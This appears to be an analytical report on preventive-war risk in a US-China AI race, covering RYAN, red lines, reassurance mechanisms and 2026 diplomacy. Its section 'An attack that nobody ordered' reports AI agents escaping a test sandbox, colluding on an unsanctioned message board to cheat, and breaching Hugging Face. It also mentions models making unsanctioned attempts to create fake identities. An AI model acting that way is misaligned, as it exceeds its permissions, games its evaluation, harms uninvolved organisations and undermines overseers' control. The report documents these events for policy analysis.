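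The reporting system made matters worse because KGB officers abroad had to send in alarming information even if they doubted it. Headquarters then became alarmed by these reports, which it had requested, and demanded more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, called this a "vicious circle".

Schaefer and colleagues found no sign that the KGB or the Stasi ranked or weighted the indicators, and the two services apparently never dealt fully with false alarms. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators. If each of those had a 10 percent chance of appearing for harmless reasons in a given month, about 23 would appear in a peaceful month, while a real attack might produce 180. An analyst who received 23 worrying reports might be alarmed unless they compared that number with the 226 indicators being watched.

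#### How close 1983 came to war

In November 1983, NATO officers practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians still argue about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

There is good evidence that the Soviets were afraid. Shortly after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment for aggression. According to the National Security Archive, American signals intelligence showed that one Soviet air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, saw the Soviet activity and chose not to raise the alert level of his own forces. In a 1990 review, published in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones,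 Blanton and Harper, 2015), the president's intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger".

The historian Simon Miles thinks the Able Archer near-miss is a myth. His paper *The War Scare That Wasn't* says that RYAN was still little more than a research project in 1983, and that many Soviet officials who would have taken part in any response left Able Archer out of their memoirs. NATO held similar exercises every year, and the Soviet bloc knew this one was coming. He also observes that scholars who use Eastern European archives tend to be more sceptical than those who rely on Western ones. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* adds, from his research, that the alert of forces in East Germany and Poland began and ended before the exercise did.

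The sceptics have the better case on the narrow question of whether a Soviet strike was close. Even the National Security Archive, which takes the scare very seriously, accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" launch. Some records are still secret, and in 2024 an American appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original of a memo in which Perroots described the danger (National Security Archive). But the Soviet fear of an attack seems to have been real, and RYAN rewarded people for adding to it. The program grew in 1984 and kept producing reports for years after relations with Washington had improved.

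In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough military superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. That fear is closer to a trailing AI power's than the name RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", suggests.

A false alarm in September 1983 may be more instructive than Able Archer. A Soviet satellite reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. *Article Review 1024* (Torigian 2021) suggests that the Soviets may have been reluctant to believe their warning systems because they had already concluded that an attack was unlikely. If so, that conclusion helped them dismiss a false alarm. A government that had spent two years convincing itself that war was coming might have believed the same warning.

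### What nobody can see from outside

RYAN's officers at least knew what they were looking for, but a government watching an AI race may not recognise the dangerous moment even with excellent spies.

Arnold's main criticism of the MAIM thesis is that it requires states to observe each other's progress, but chips and data centres are the easiest things to observe. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter just as much but leave little for a satellite to photograph. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies were spending on their frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

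States can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence and begins sabotage. In another, American spies miss a powerful new design until it is too late. A state might also understate its progress to avoid sabotage, and a rival that caught it doing so would have trouble believing anything it said afterwards.

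Closer spying would help, but a spy with enough access to check a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods or damage its work. Arnold expects spying to be harder for the United States, because Chinese laboratories are more difficult to infiltrate and many American ones have poor security. China, if it trails, may therefore misjudge its rival's progress less often than the United States does.

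#### Whether red lines can develop

Even with perfect information, governments would lack an agreed level of capability at which AI becomes an intolerable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line (a limit that a state threatens to enforce by sabotage). They instead propose intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research.

They also argue that a red line need not be exact. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, yet no rival has used one to take down the American power grid. Courts routinely apply inexact terms like "reasonable". Governments could start with a rough limit and clarify it through talks. If talks failed, an early act of sabotage would show the leading state that it had gone too far.

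The comparison with the power grid isn't very convincing, because everyone can see a blackout, while only insiders can see whether people still direct a laboratory's research. People are likely to lose that role gradually, as human researchers approve more and more work that they no longer fully follow. A vague red line could make the leader more careful but still leave the trailing power unable to tell whether anyone had crossed it.

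Norms may well develop anyway, as they did for nuclear weapons. But they usually develop in response to incidents, and governments would be most likely to misread the first few.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

During 2026 American companies repeatedly gave one of the signs in the catalogue, by holding back their strongest models.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A suspicious observer could have guessed that the American government wanted the model for itself. But within weeks, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly and at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

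Anthropic gave Axios a different explanation for its unreleased "Model 2". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports the company's statement that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to sell, as a standard part of research. But its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, as a company would also do if it wanted AI to speed up the building of better AI.

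The November reports of much stronger unreleased models were more alarming. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models were hard to contain in tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

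All this is weak evidence of a planned breakaway, because every model is internal before its release. Suppose a company would hold back its best model 95 percent of the time when the leader was about to break away, and 80 percent of the time when it wasn't. A rival that put the chance of a breakaway at 1 percent should then raise its estimate to only about 1.2 percent after seeing a model held back.

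Even the innocent explanation confirms much of what a rival fears. Employees who say a model is too dangerous to sell imply that it is very capable, and its owner can use it for research without releasing it. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A Chinese analyst could believe the safety explanation and still worry about how far ahead the unreleased models were.

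More informative signs would be how long companies kept their best models internal and how much computing they moved from customers to research. Outsiders could partly observe the shift in computing, since customers would notice if a company rationed its services or sharply raised its prices.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026 someone broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an autonomous AI system had run the whole operation, carrying out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company didn't know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

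The attackers were OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The company had been testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated, but the agents got out and looked for material that would help them with the test. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside researchers who investigated, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Greenblatt (2026)).

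The timeline shows how hard it would have been for anyone to get a clear answer about the breach. According to OpenAI, its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20 and disclosed it publicly the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent".

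If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory, its investigators would have seen a large, coordinated and persistent operation. They might also have found the name of an OpenAI server, as Hugging Face's investigators did. On July 14, Beijing could have concluded that the United States was using its best AI company to prepare a disabling attack. If Chinese officials had asked, the American government would probably have known nothing, and OpenAI could have issued a good-faith denial that would have looked like a lie a week later.

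Investigators usually try to find out which computers an attack came from and who controls them. In this case, correct answers to both questions would have pointed to a hostile act by a leading American company, and investigators could have wrongly assumed that someone there had ordered it.

The break-in was unusually serious, but AI models have exceeded their instructions in other cases too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models escape from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online.

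As such incidents become more common, a burst of intrusions becomes a weaker sign of attack. In the earlier example, harmless bursts appeared 10 percent of the time. If stray AI agents raised that to 30 percent, a burst would lift the estimated chance of an attack from 1 percent to only 2.6 percent, instead of 7.5 percent.

A state could also attack on purpose and plausibly blame a stray agent from a test that went wrong. To be believed, an innocent leading state would have to open its records to people the victim trusts. OpenAI did let outside researchers in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at its offices for a total of six days. But they came from METR and Redwood Research, both American research groups, and Beijing might not accept their word about an attack on China.

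The right response to an attack depends heavily on who was responsible. Predd and colleagues ran another exercise four times, in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so they put a high value on identifying the attacker quickly.

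If no one ordered an attack, retaliation can't deter the agents that carried it out, though it might frighten their owner into guarding them better. Learning that no one ordered it may not make the victim feel much safer either, because a leading state that couldn't prevent the attack can't credibly promise that it won't happen again. The victim could ask for an explanation through the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September 2026, but Washington can pass on only what its companies know, and OpenAI took a week to work out what its agents had done.

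## What a leader can do to make a strike less attractive

A leader that means its rival no harm can still end up at war with it, because the rival can't be sure of the leader's intentions. A reassuring statement is easy to make, and a ruthless leader would make the same one. Even an honest promise is subject to the commitment problem, since the leader will be much stronger by the time it has to keep the promise, and so freer to break it.

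Patell and Guest look for promises that might still hold, and they have a narrow one in mind. The United States could keep developing AI and maintain its lead, but it would commit not to use an overwhelming advantage to threaten another country's survival.

### Five ways to back a promise

A government can commit itself by making a promise that would hurt it to break. For example, an American president could publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. Breaking the vow would damage the country's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt the damage would be enough to matter. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with overwhelming power may no longer need their cooperation.

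The leading government could fund research into making AI systems obey a written rule against violating other countries' sovereignty. Money it spends immediately and can't recover is a sunk cost. If it also bound itself to keep funding the research every year, whatever else it did, the later payments would be installment costs. Neither kind of spending would reassure a rival much, because developers want obedient models anyway.

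A reducible cost is one that a government pays now but recovers if it keeps its promise. To back a promise not to attack a rival, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids a problem with putting money in escrow, where the United States could behave well until it got the money back and then attack. It might still try to take the chips by force, but it would have to deal with the host and the rival at the same time. However, chips abroad may be easier for an enemy to hit, as Amazon found in the Gulf.

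Finally, a foreclosure guarantee would make the promise very hard or impossible to break. The United States might build AI systems that refuse to help design weapons for a first strike, even when the government asks. It could also build limits into the weapons themselves, such as missiles that disable themselves when they enter a rival's airspace. A foreclosure guarantee would be the most reassuring option if it worked, but nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. An AI that never worked on weapons could still make discoveries with military uses, or help build a successor without the restriction. Requiring every later generation of AI to inherit the restriction would also make it hard to correct if it turned out to be a mistake.

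### What the formal model shows

The appendices to Patell and Guest's paper model the four kinds of cost in a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal, such as a promise or a payment, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 20. If the leader uses its advantage, the rival loses 100, and an aggressive leader gains 50. A restrained leader gains nothing. The table shows what an aggressive leader would do once it had the advantage:

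| Signal | Payoff from using the advantage | Payoff from holding back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise that costs 30 to break | 20 | 0 | Uses it |
| A promise that costs 60 to break | −10 | 0 | Holds back |
| A payment of 15, now or later, whatever it does | 35 | −15 | Uses it |
| 60 in escrow, returned if it holds back | −10 | 0 | Holds back |

Tied hands and reducible costs restrain an aggressive leader only if the penalty for seeking dominance is at least as large as the gain from it. Sunk and installment costs never restrain such a leader, because it incurs them whether or not it seeks dominance.

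The sacrifices a leader makes to avoid a war don't reveal its intentions. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 50. The restrained leader would therefore refuse any sacrifice large enough to put off the aggressive one.

Even when the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough, both kinds of leader usually make the same promise, so the rival still doesn't know which kind it faces. The rival is safe only because neither kind would profit from breaking the promise. However, an aggressive leader that would rather fight now than hold an advantage it can't use might refuse to make the promise, which would reveal that it is aggressive.

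A promise of restraint may not survive a change of government. In the model, the rival waits only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no higher than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. With those losses set at 20 and 100, the limit is 20 percent. This assumes that the penalty for breaking the promise is too small to deter a newly aggressive government. A penalty of 60 would deter a government that valued dominance at 50, but not a successor that valued it at 80.

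By the same fraction, nuclear-armed rivals may need less reassurance. If the trailing power would lose 90 from a war instead of 20, it should wait unless it is more than 90 percent sure that the leader will dominate it.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Most rivals would be less certain, and the leader can benefit from their doubts.

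Under the 20 percent threshold, a rival that is sure the leader will gain the advantage will wait only if it puts the chance of abuse at 20 percent or less. If the rival instead thinks there is a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the leader will get it if so, it can tolerate a chance of abuse of about 56 percent. If its estimate of that chance starts at 80 percent, the overall danger that the leader will gain the advantage and abuse it is 29 percent, and the rival has reason to attack. If the leader can bring the estimate down to 50 percent, the overall danger falls to 18 percent and the rival should wait, even though it still thinks the leader is as likely as not to abuse the advantage.

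Several modest measures might together make a strike less attractive. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programs, and requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. Such laws would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run first strike might fall outside that definition because it might involve no service members and end within a week.

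These measures can also backfire. A rival may take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the weapons are on their way. In the example, if the rival's estimate that the leader will get the advantage rose from 60 to 80 percent, the overall danger would be 24 percent instead of 18. That is lower than the original 29 percent but still above the 20 percent threshold, so the rival would have reason to attack despite the leader's better reputation.

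### Making an attack less useful

A leader can also leave the rival's suspicions alone and make an attack less rewarding. In a slightly fuller version of the same calculation, the trailing power attacks if

chance the attack works × chance of domination × loss from domination > cost of war.

| Change | Expected benefit of attacking | Cost of war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32 | 20 | Attack |
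| The leader's promises halve the chance of domination | 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16 | 20 | Wait |
| The leader's AI program becomes harder to disable | 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 | 20 | Wait |
| The trailing power finds defences against the leader's AI | 0.8 × 0.4 × 50 = 16 | 20 | Wait |
| The leader can retaliate more heavily | 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32 | 40 | Wait |

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy mainly makes the leader's AI program harder to disable. They want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. These measures are meant to help avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A trailing power that followed the same advice would have less to lose from coming second.

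In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" that would reduce the incentive to strike in several ways. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, closely monitor each other's progress, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Most importantly, the United States would disperse, hide and defend its AI systems, prepare the rest of society for disruption, and keep the ability to retaliate. Mazarr argues that a secure ability to retaliate kept the peace in the Cold War, and that the MAIM thesis gets this backwards by relying on a constant threat to strike first.

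A pledge not to attack directly addresses the trailing power's fear of a disabling attack, though a leader could secretly break it through sabotage. The pledge does little to ease the fear of being overtaken. Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and if China did the same, both would keep racing. He thinks they could tolerate this because he expects AI to advance gradually, but he accepts that leaders who did not expect gradual progress might still be tempted to attack.

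Making the leader's program more resilient gives the trailing power less reason to attack, but the trailing power remains just as frightened and may race harder instead. Resilience can also weaken the leader's promises. The chips held abroad are reassuring because someone else can destroy them, and a leader that nobody could hurt would have no collateral to offer. Protecting the leader's program is therefore most stabilising if the trailing power can still retaliate.

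### Objections to reassurance

Patell and Guest argue that reassuring rivals would benefit the United States, because a preventive war would do it great damage even if it won. Some Americans would object that reassurance gives away a hard-won advantage, but Patell and Guest reply that the country would give up only the ability to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war. They leave open how to stop rivals from using the threat of war to extract larger concessions.

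The objection that nobody could check the promise is harder to answer. To verify a foreclosure guarantee, a rival would have to confirm that every AI system it knew about was harmless and that no others existed. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so an inspection would soon be out of date. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking much of the computing in the United States. Patell and Guest find simpler limits more promising. A missile that has to detect whether its country has been attacked could be fooled, perhaps by its own side, but one that only has to detect its own location would be easier to trust. Chips in a foreign warehouse are even easier to check, because the host can count them.

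An aggressive leader could also fake restraint. The formal model largely allows for this with sunk and installment costs, so the penalty has to depend on what the leader does later. It is unclear whether any government would accept a penalty that large. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely today that the United States would agree to the more drastic mechanisms, and they aren't sure it should.

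A government's promises may matter even when companies are building the AI, because rivals may not distinguish between the companies and the state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American statement called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred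 term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement called it AI.

The channel could make either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It offers no protection against a deliberate attack, which the attacker could deny over the same channel, and it doesn't affect who is ahead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Other accounts of the meeting differ:

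- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, and says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.
- EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) emphasises disagreement. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.
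- Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, says they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

Neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

If both sides maintained human control, a machine would be less likely to start a war by itself. But a human can still order a disabling attack, so a trailing power that fears the leader's intentions gains little from this.

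The fear of being overtaken may even have grown that week. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that China's chip industry was probably many years behind.

Trump also gave Xi a more personal assurance that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This comes close to admitting that the promise might not outlast them. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and his term ends in January 2029. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already saw the changing politics in Washington as a test of the improved relationship.

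### Slowing down as reassurance

A leader could also slow its own AI development, which bears more directly on the fear of being overtaken. For example, a law could require its laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would matter most in an intelligence explosion. If each generation of AI took 30 days to build the next, six generations would take six months. Five waits of 60 to 90 days would stretch that to between 16 and 21 months. If each generation took a year, the same waits would add only about a year to a total of six years. A sudden shift in power is much more likely than a gradual one to cause a preventive war, so a rule that mainly slowed the fastest progress could reassure a trailing power. It would also give that power time to catch up or negotiate.

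The wait wouldn't prevent a disabling attack, because the leader could use the models it already had. It also wouldn't reassure a trailing power that expected to stay behind however fast AI advanced. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory is using a model internally, so Beijing might not trust the rule unless it could send inspectors. If Chinese developers didn't have to wait as well, the American government might suspend the rule once it saw them catching up.
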